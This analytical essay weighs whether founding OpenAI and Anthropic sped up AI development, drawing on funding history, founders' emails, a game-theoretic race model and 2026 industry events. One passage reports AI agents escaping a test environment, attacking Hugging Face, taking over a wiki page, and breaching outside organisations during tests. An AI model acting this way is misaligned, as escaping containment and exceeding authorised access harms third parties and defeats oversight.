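Anthropic gives two reasons for building the most capable models it can, and they rely on different baselines. One, from *Core views*, is that safety research has to use frontier models, since some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. That research needs an institution that can train such models and puts safety first. This argument fits the missing-organisation version, because Anthropic's claim is that scattered researchers could not have done the work. It could be true even if Anthropic sped up the race, and the company said it must keep safety-motivated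 research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology.

The other reason appears in a passage from Anthropic quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic thinks it better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This is the other-founders version, and it relies mostly on "regardless", which amounts to setting p close to 1.

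Amodei's account of Claude's first release is some evidence about whether that is right. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed releasing it for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it hesitated to be the one to "kick off a race". His worry makes sense only if Anthropic's release could have changed the timing. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started without Claude. So Anthropic's restraint seems to have delayed the race by a few months at most, which supports the idea that Anthropic was replaceable in 2022. But the company that replaced it was OpenAI, another safety-motivated lab, so the episode is weak evidence about what companies with other founders would have done.

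Even if a careless lab would have taken Anthropic's place, the value of having careful founders depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the careless lab's models turn out fine as well. If it is nearly impossible, both labs fail, and a forum critic of Anthropic's plan has argued that scaling models quickly is then very risky whoever does it. Careful founders matter most in between, where alignment would succeed with a lot of effort that a careless company would not make. Anthropic also expected its research to matter most in intermediate cases, although it said it did not know which case we are in.

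### A funder who took the lab as given

Open Philanthropy acted on this sort of reasoning in 2017. According to its *OpenAI general support* (2017), it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other member, oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

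Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and said that the case for the grant depended on it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. If AI that could transform society arrived within about 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force, or if its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

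That last test compares OpenAI with Karnofsky on the board against OpenAI without him. The lab, its staff and its founders are the same in both worlds, and only a small part of its leadership differs. This was a sensible test for a funder, because the company already existed and had other money. But a grant can pass it even if OpenAI's existence made the world more dangerous.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. People this close to a lab may find it hard to imagine the field without that lab, though this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's judgement was wrong.

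Ben Hoffman, who had already accused OpenAI of making humanity less safe, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the deal was a way for the two organisations to validate each other rather than a purchase of influence. He thought OpenAI did not need the money and gained endorsement instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Endorsement could matter for acceleration in a way that the money did not, if it led worried researchers to take jobs at OpenAI. One defender of the grant named this as its main possible downside, but guessed that having those people at OpenAI was good on balance.

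Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, later reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". This is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had launched more than a year earlier with much larger pledges. His best guess was that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019. Other early donors might also have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed things down.

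A sceptic answered that research at the frontier is partly luck. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in big investors. With $30 million, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. With $60 million it is about 45 per cent. So an extra $30 million could matter a great deal to a lab with little money, but hardly at all to one that could already afford a thousand attempts. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI could probably have got more money from its original backers, and that investors reward smaller successes along the way. I find him more convincing on this, although pledged money is not the same as cash in hand, so the grant may still have made some difference.

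Others weighed speed against safety directly. One person suggested that making OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade for making the race 0.001 per cent faster. A critic of the grant thought even a 0.1 per cent speed-up would do more harm than the 5 per cent would do good, but said they could be persuaded otherwise. If AGI was 20 years away, a 0.1 per cent speed-up would bring it forward by about a week. Refusing that trade seems odd, but nobody in the exchange could say whether the grant had made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment.

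The board seat didn't last in the form that Open Philanthropy had wanted. Karnofsky left, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, later joined the board, and in November 2023 she and other directors dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. One forum participant thinks that losing the seat destroyed the value of the deal. Defenders of the deal had pointed to OpenAI's promise, earlier in 2023, to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on alignment. A critic noted that the promise covered the computing power OpenAI had then. If that power grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate the critic cited for training runs, the promised amount would be less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's total by 2027.

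### Companies with other founders in 2026

If worried founders make a lab more careful, companies without them should be less careful. Meta, xAI and Google are the obvious comparisons for OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 all five had a chance to show how they would act.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises its three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China. He asked for checkpoints that a model must pass before going further, not an open-ended halt. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks,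 access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic.

The other company heads responded quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter that Tallinn signed, and he launched xAI a few months later. Berkowitz overlooks this letter in describing Musk as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

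Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have good reasons to make their models safe, since customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and courts can hold companies liable for harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to wait. He supported independent evaluators and suggested that labs spend most of their computing on products instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

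Meta fits the prediction only in part. It was the only one of the five companies whose head rejected coordination, but it had also held back a model on its own. Google and xAI are weak tests of the prediction because Google's endorsement came from Hassabis, who co-founded one of the three safety-motivated labs, and xAI's came from a co-founder of another.

OpenAI paused some training after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote in a post that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. In the same post, he called the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn also reports that a different swarm of OpenAI's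 agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. No similar breaches seem to have come to light at Meta, xAI or Google. Taken at face value, this counts against the other-founders defence, since the agents that broke into other people's systems belonged to the two companies that were supposed to be more careful, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have had more capable agents, tested them harder, or disclosed more. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spend six days investigating the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page report. Platformer noted that OpenAI was not obliged to make that much detail public.

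Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came later, when it delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), it would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal and run. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and related work, more than 100 others were following, and smaller research runs continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Hours after the announcement, Altman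 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system should become.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much less substantial compared with the accelerations that critics allege. If Anthropic's existence had brought AGI forward by a year, offsetting that would take nearly nine delays of this length, and every other company would have to wait too.

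There are also reasons to be careful about the endorsements. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the calls were otherwise a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge.

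The larger problem is that none of these companies developed independently, so comparing them is like running a drug trial in which the control group also gets some of the drug. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous models, the other companies followed within months. He has also said that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. Zvi thinks it draws other companies into both a race towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and he considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" still woefully inadequate.

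This influence could bias the comparison in either direction. If Meta delayed Muse partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had made such delays normal, then Meta's conduct makes a lab with other founders look more careful than it would have been, and the safety-motivated labs did more good than the comparison shows. But if Meta is spending so heavily on advanced AI because OpenAI and Anthropic showed that it was worth spending on, Meta would have moved more slowly without them, and the comparison understates the acceleration they caused. Both could easily be true. A better way to see how a large company behaves without these rivals is to look at one before they existed, and the best candidate is Google.

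## Baseline three: Google leads alone

In this baseline nobody starts OpenAI in December 2015, so Anthropic's founders never leave it to start Anthropic. Google already has DeepMind and Google Brain. OpenAI's founders had this scenario in mind when they started it, and they explained in emails what they thought was wrong with it.

### The email of 25 May 2015

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages from the record of Musk's later lawsuit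 against Altman.

Altman moved from the claim that nobody can stop AI to the question of who should build it first, without considering when it would arrive. Even if AI can't be stopped, a second well-funded group trying to build it could make it arrive years earlier. So a critic can agree with Altman about inevitability and still think that founding OpenAI was a mistake.

There is more about the fear of Google in the later messages, which a LessWrong user compiled as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. He also proposed that five people decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what would be good for the world. That would give more than one person control, but five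 is a small number for a future he called distributed. The five were Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz.

By February 2016 Musk thought the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Three days later, while telling Brockman to offer recruits more money, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The word "dictatorship", often used to summarise this fear, comes from a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." They shared the concern, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator himself.

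### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, Musk testified that he wanted a non-profit counterweight to Google after a heated argument with its co-founder Larry Page, who had called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". He also recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page answering that it would be fine so long as AI survived, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026).

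Musk is the source for both remarks, and he had a case to win. The emails show that he was worried about Google ten years before the trial, but they can't show what Page believed. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had never cared about AI safety, only about "Elon Musk on top". Some evidence supported a less flattering account of Musk. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that he had proposed a for-profit element before OpenAI was public. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and then died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

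The founders seem to have sincerely feared concentrated power, though each was quickest to fear it in someone else's hands. The court did not settle the matter, because the jury rejected Musk's claims in May for being filed too late and did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead. If so, this baseline came quite close to happening, and a slightly stronger Google in 2015 might have been enough to bring it about. According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its quarrel with Musk, he left in February 2018 saying that OpenAI's probability of success was zero, that Google needed a relevant competitor, and that he would build one himself at Tesla.

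### Two verdicts on a lone leader

To the founders, Google leading alone meant that one company would decide what AGI was for, and nobody would be strong enough to object. In answers for a Wired article in March 2016, Brockman wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check", though he did not claim to have all the answers.

This argument is stronger if the danger is a tyrant than if it is an accident. If the danger is that nobody can control a very capable AI, more developers means more chances for one of them to get it wrong. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record made a similar point to Musk, warning that giving AI away might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever agreed that it could if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, because an unscrupulous person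 with enough hardware could then build the unsafe one. He proposed that OpenAI share less of its science as AGI came closer, and Musk replied, "Yup". Under that plan, though, OpenAI would be the only check on Google when AGI was close.

Critics think the lone leader was the better hope. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in early 2023, Scott Alexander wrote that the main thing alignment people wanted to avoid in the early 2010s was a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Alexander wrote that Musk then founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave".

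A reader asked who "everyone" in the story was, since it certainly wasn't Nvidia, the big technology companies or academia. The objection is fair, because a plan that most of the relevant companies had never heard of would have been fragile. It was also a plan for DeepMind, which belonged to Google by 2015. Hassabis has said he would like to slow down, but he would have needed Google's executives to agree, and if Musk's account of Page is even half right, that was not guaranteed. Some people also distrust Hassabis himself. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator".

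Alexander's post also explains why a leader might save its lead for later. Suppose that careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can slow down for two years at any time before the others catch up. If they do it now, alignment researchers get two more years to study chatbots. If they wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, the researchers can spend those two years studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which is more useful.

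Alexander was describing how people at OpenAI might justify going fast, and he didn't believe the justification. He thought OpenAI's leads had lasted only months, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models soon after GPT. The case for a lone Google relies on nearly the same plan, so anyone who rejects that plan for OpenAI needs a reason to expect Google's lead to last longer. The obvious reason is that OpenAI wouldn't have existed to catch up, but whether Google would have kept its lead also depends on who else would have tried.

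### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when competition should make AI developers careless. In the model, n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

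Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in ability usually decide the race.

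A team with no rivals wins whatever it does. Its expected payoff is s, so it chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.595, and it expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. They stop at s = 0.5, the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each team then expects 0.25, and cutting further to 0.4 would bring it only about 0.24. Each now expects half of what it would if both had chosen total safety, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent.

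The general result comes from balancing two small effects. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(en)

as long as µ is smaller than en. Otherwise the teams choose total safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so five teams in the same conditions would face a risk of 80 per cent.

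Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the best team and the second best matters. Calling that gap Δ, the best team chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to cut its own safety far enough to win. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

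| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity (e) always makes the race safer, and so does making capability more important (µ). Extra teams make it more dangerous when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and when every team knows all of them. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent if µ = 1, but lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 per cent if µ = 5. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

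More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows somebody is close behind has a reason to hurry. Which of the two better-informed cases is more dangerous depends on enmity and µ (last two rows of the table). Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

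### What the model leaves out

The model represents the founders' fear of Google as enmity. Altman's wish for somebody other than Google to get there first is a mild form of it, and Musk's "one mind to rule the world" is a strong one. This explains how two sensible people could disagree about the same race. In the earlier two-team case with e = 1, someone who thinks a successful Google would be as bad as a disaster gets 0 if Google runs alone and 0.25 if they enter the race, so they should enter. A bystander who cares only that the AI works gets 1 if Google runs alone and 0.5 if there is a race, so they should want the newcomer to stay out.

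The model doesn't include time. It can show that a second team makes the winner less careful, but not whether a second team makes AGI arrive sooner, so it supports the critics on risk and gives no evidence either way on acceleration. It also assumes that a lone team knows how to be totally safe and has no reason to hurry except its rivals. Google's shareholders could push it to hurry even without rivals, and its researchers could make a mistake.

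A reader of the LessWrong post *AI arms race* raised a different difficulty, that a team may need some safety for its AI to work at all. This is surely true of ordinary safety, for the reason Zuckerberg gave about customers, but it helps less with failures that would appear only once the system was very powerful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and more immediate reward, but it built up a private risk with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices could come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only from a taste for risk. This fits the model, in which rivals undercut each other. But every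 participant had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how careful the same people would have been alone.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The paper disputes this, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, OpenAI's founders had to count Google's reaction as a downside of entering, and the 2015 email doesn't mention any such reaction.

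### Fewer companies to stop

Some critics care less about how a lone leader would behave than about how easily others could stop it. In a forum discussion of whether the world would be safer if OpenAI took over Anthropic, one participant said no, because the race would go on with the other players. Another thought this a common mistake. They argued that ending the race today requires two rival companies to stop mattering, while if nobody had founded Anthropic it would require only one, which is easier. They said the objection treats removing a lab as a single move after which nobody acts again, when governments, campaigners and the remaining companies would go on acting from a better position.

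Removing OpenAI in 2015 might have changed little by 2018 but a great deal by 2026, if it meant that a regulator had only one company to inspect or that Google could slow down without needing anyone else's agreement.

One reply was that closing a single firm that has absorbed everybody's staff and computers may be no easier than closing two firms half as big. The other was that the labs are like snowballs colliding as they roll downhill, so stopping one lets the other grow faster. Without OpenAI, Google would be a richer and more powerful company for a government to confront, which is close to what the founders feared, though it might also be more willing to be careful. Another participant noted that a company has a one in two chance of winning a two-way race and a one in three chance of winning a three-way race, so in the two-way race its own spending on safety brings it 50% more benefit.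 This is the 1/n in the race model.

The person who started the discussion thought that Alphabet, Google's parent, taking over both OpenAI and Anthropic would lower the risk of extinction, because Alphabet has better security and less commercial need to advance AI quickly. They judged that creating OpenAI was bad in retrospect and that creating Anthropic was good. These views are consistent because, once OpenAI existed, removing Anthropic would only have reduced a three-way race to a two-way one, not left Google alone.

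### Would Google have been alone?

The emails contain quite a lot of evidence that Google was not the only large company investing in AI. In February 2016, while setting salaries, Brockman listed what others were paying. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's recruits about $1.25 million a year and was paying another candidate $800,000. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion because a smaller number would sound hopeless next to "what Google or Facebook are spending". Later that year, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, to speed up deep learning on Microsoft's cloud.

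None of this proves that Facebook, Apple or Microsoft would have tried to build AGI. They wanted better products and the people who could make them. But they had the money and some of the researchers, and they could have changed their minds quickly if Google had shown that very large models worked. If Facebook had taken OpenAI's place, the world would still not have had a single careful leader, and Zuckerberg would have been an unpromising rival from the critics' point of view. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up".

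*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The number is a bit misleading here because it doesn't show how many programmes could afford to compete with Google. China is a more serious potential rival to Google, but some of its urgency may have come from OpenAI. A comment under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* mentions a Peking University professor who, after ChatGPT, told a Communist Party conference that China should go all-in to beat the United States to AGI.

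Google itself would also have been stronger. Brockman's list includes Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, whom he called its best researcher and expected Google to fight for. Google had evidently offered Sutskever a great deal too, and DeepMind had made an offer to another founding member. Without OpenAI, some of these people would have stayed at Google or gone there, which would have lengthened Google's lead but also made it faster. One critic compares the situation to a running race in which the organiser bans two of the three best runners, so that the winning time gets slower on average. That comparison leaves out the researchers who would have made Google faster.

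### Would a lone Google have hurried?

Releasing a model and scaling it up are separate decisions, and a lone Google had much more reason to delay release than scaling. It earned its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could threaten that income. People on the Effective Altruism Forum attributed Google's sudden urgency after ChatGPT to the threat to search, not to any ideas about AGI. Without a rival threatening search, Google could have kept its language models internal for years.

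Scaling is harder to judge. Google's rapid answer to GPT shows it had the people and the chips, but not that it would have trained a model of that size without the example. In 2016 even Sutskever thought the main obstacle to AI was a lack of ideas and that large computer clusters mattered less. OpenAI concluded only in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. Google could have found that money much more easily. DeepMind also wanted to build AGI, so it would have had a use for the money even without competitors.

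If Google had scaled in private, the race would have looked slower than it was. OpenAI defended its releases by arguing that people need time with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Alexander replied that a company that really believed this would wait for society to adapt to each model before releasing the next, which OpenAI plainly wasn't doing. A patient Google could have done that. It could also have released nothing, and the public would then have learned about powerful AI late, from the one company that had it.

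Musk has since changed his mind about the effect of founding OpenAI. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and the later split that created Anthropic, had ended up speeding up AI. MyJoyOnline quotes his conclusion, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI". His statement about OpenAI and Anthropic is an admission by somebody who was there, but his conclusion is convenient for him as the owner of xAI. If every road does lead to acceleration, OpenAI can't have made much difference and the admission is unimportant.

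### A lead of two years or ten

How bad OpenAI's founding looks depends largely on how long Google would have stayed ahead. Suppose Google reaches the threshold of AGI first, its nearest rival gets there some years later and will not wait, and researchers need four years at the threshold to make AGI safe. Google can use each year of its lead either to wait while researchers work on safety or to be the only company with AGI.

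With a two-year lead, Google could delay AGI for safety work by two years at most, and the work would be only half done when a rival caught up. Two years is still more than the few months that leading companies seem to have had in reality, so critics can say that OpenAI reduced the time for safety work, but not that it destroyed a safe outcome. OpenAI's founders would also have had less to fear, because Google would have had AGI to itself for at most two years, and for no time at all if it had used its whole lead for safety work.

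A ten-year lead makes both sides' arguments much stronger. Google can finish the safety work and still have AGI to itself for six years, or skip the work and have it for ten, which is probably long enough to make its position permanent. The critics would be right that OpenAI had ruined the best chance of developing AGI carefully, and the founders would be right that nobody should have that much power. Which side a reader takes would then depend on whether they think Google would have used its lead to finish the safety work, and on what they think it would have done with the six years.

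A long lead is the harder of the two to believe in. Alexander described leads of a few months in a crowded field where companies watched each other closely, so they probably understate the lead Google could have had alone. One reader of his post doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months, which would fit a lead of a year or so. But the falling price of computing limits how long Google could have stayed ahead, just as it limits how far any group of enthusiasts could have brought AGI forward. A ten-year lead would have required Facebook, Microsoft and the large Chinese firms all to ignore Google's work while it became cheap to copy.

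## Baseline four: a slower field led by universities

In this baseline, no company spends heavily on larger neural networks until it has a product that needs them. Grant-funded university groups do much of the leading work. Google, Microsoft and Facebook still have research departments that publish papers and improve translation, search and advertising, but none of them is trying to build AGI.

A slower field led by universities is harder to specify than a world missing one company, because removing OpenAI would still leave DeepMind, which also wanted AGI and had Google's money. Anyone who uses this baseline has to remove both companies, or suppose that DeepMind kept to games and OpenAI never trained GPT-3. This world can diverge from actual history as late as 2019, between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

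The other-founders baseline assumed zero acceleration, and this one has a similar problem. It assumes that nobody bets on scale, which already builds in a delay, so it can't be evidence that OpenAI sped anything up. People who use it need a separate argument about how long the delay would have lasted.

### Few organisations were betting on scale

For a while, universities could produce important results cheaply. A group at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet in 2012 on two graphics cards. Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and Alec Radford at OpenAI soon trained one to predict the next word in a large amount of ordinary text. This was a natural thing to try. After that, somebody had to spend millions of dollars on a much larger version before knowing whether it would be useful. Google at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively.

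One participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later. They thought few organisations could have scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 or invested in training on human preferences, and that even fewer would have tried either soon. They chose ChatGPT as the milestone because it was when the wider world noticed. They expected that once something like it existed, larger language models would be the obvious next step, and a model like GPT-4 would follow within three years. They called the figure an eyeballed guess and asked for better ones.

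Staff at Conjecture, an AI alignment company, went further. They thought that training one large general model was an accident of history, because science often fails to take the most efficient path. Researchers might have stayed with systems of explicit symbols and rules, or split problems into parts and used a small network for each. On this view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the direction of the field by making scaling famous.

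The bet on scaling was more unusual than it may now seem. Within about two years of GPT-3, several organisations had built their own versions, Facebook was giving one away, and people in the field were dismissing the results as mere engineering that nobody could have doubted. People who now say that somebody would have scaled up anyway may be remembering what the field thought in 2022 rather than in 2019.

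Reasoning models might be a second example. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Asking a model to reason step by step is a simpler and older trick. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) claims that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the trick a few years before most people did, and that labs began training models to use it once it became public. If a useful trick can stay obscure for years while anyone can try it, an expensive method built on that trick could stay obscure for longer. In a world led by universities, AI Dungeon's players would also have had no large model to try the trick on.

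The evidence is weaker for reasoning models than for GPT-3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months after o1, and in February 2024 it had already published work on using reinforcement learning to train models to do mathematics. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had published a way of training a model on its own successful reasoning. Because several groups were that close, o1 probably brought reasoning models forward by months.

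### Cheaper computing would have tempted someone

The case against a long delay starts from falling prices. Suppose a training run of GPT-3's size cost $5 million in 2020 and a well-funded university group could spend $100,000. The price would have to fall fiftyfold, which takes between five and six halvings. If the price halves every two years, the group can afford the run in 2031, and if better chips and methods together halve it every year, before the end of 2025. So universities could have trained a model like GPT-3 five to eleven years late without anyone risking a large sum.

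Universities might have trained a model the size of GPT-3 sooner by pooling their money. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, trained a language model slightly larger than GPT-3 on a public French supercomputer. BigScience was following OpenAI's example, so it doesn't show that academics would have had the idea themselves, but it does show that publicly funded researchers could get the money for such a model within about two years of wanting one.

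A company might also have noticed the gains from scaling, since the early measurements that Amodei recalled were cheap enough for others to repeat. Once a company believes such measurements, it can raise its spending much faster than computing prices fall. If prices halve every two years, a tenfold drop takes more than six years, but a rich company can multiply its budget by ten in one year.

Whether the delay lasts until AGI therefore depends on whether the slower world's budgets catch up first. Suppose nobody will spend more than $10 billion on a training run, and companies reach that ceiling in 2030 in the actual world and in 2033 in the slower one. If AGI needs the amount of computing that $10 billion will buy in 2035, both worlds get it in 2035 and the early spending makes no difference to the date. If AGI needs only what $10 billion buys in 2031, the actual world gets it in 2031 and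 the slower world gets it by 2033, up to two years later.

This example assumes that computing costs the same in both worlds, which probably makes the recovery look quicker than it would be. Without large customers for AI chips, chip designers would have had less reason to improve them, and fewer engineers would have learned to use thousands of chips together. Manheim's story, which starts slowly and finishes fast, needed a separate change in the chip industry to avoid this problem.

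### The argument over compute and insight

A 2023 forum discussion under Andrew Critch's essay *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* set out the underlying disagreement more fully. Critch (2023), who had worked on reducing existential risk for about 12 years, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the risk from AI overall, mainly because its products were useful enough, and wrong often enough, for the public to start discussing AI in concrete terms. He thought people were attacking OpenAI too much because it was more open than its rivals, and that the attacks would teach other companies to be less open. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20 per cent.

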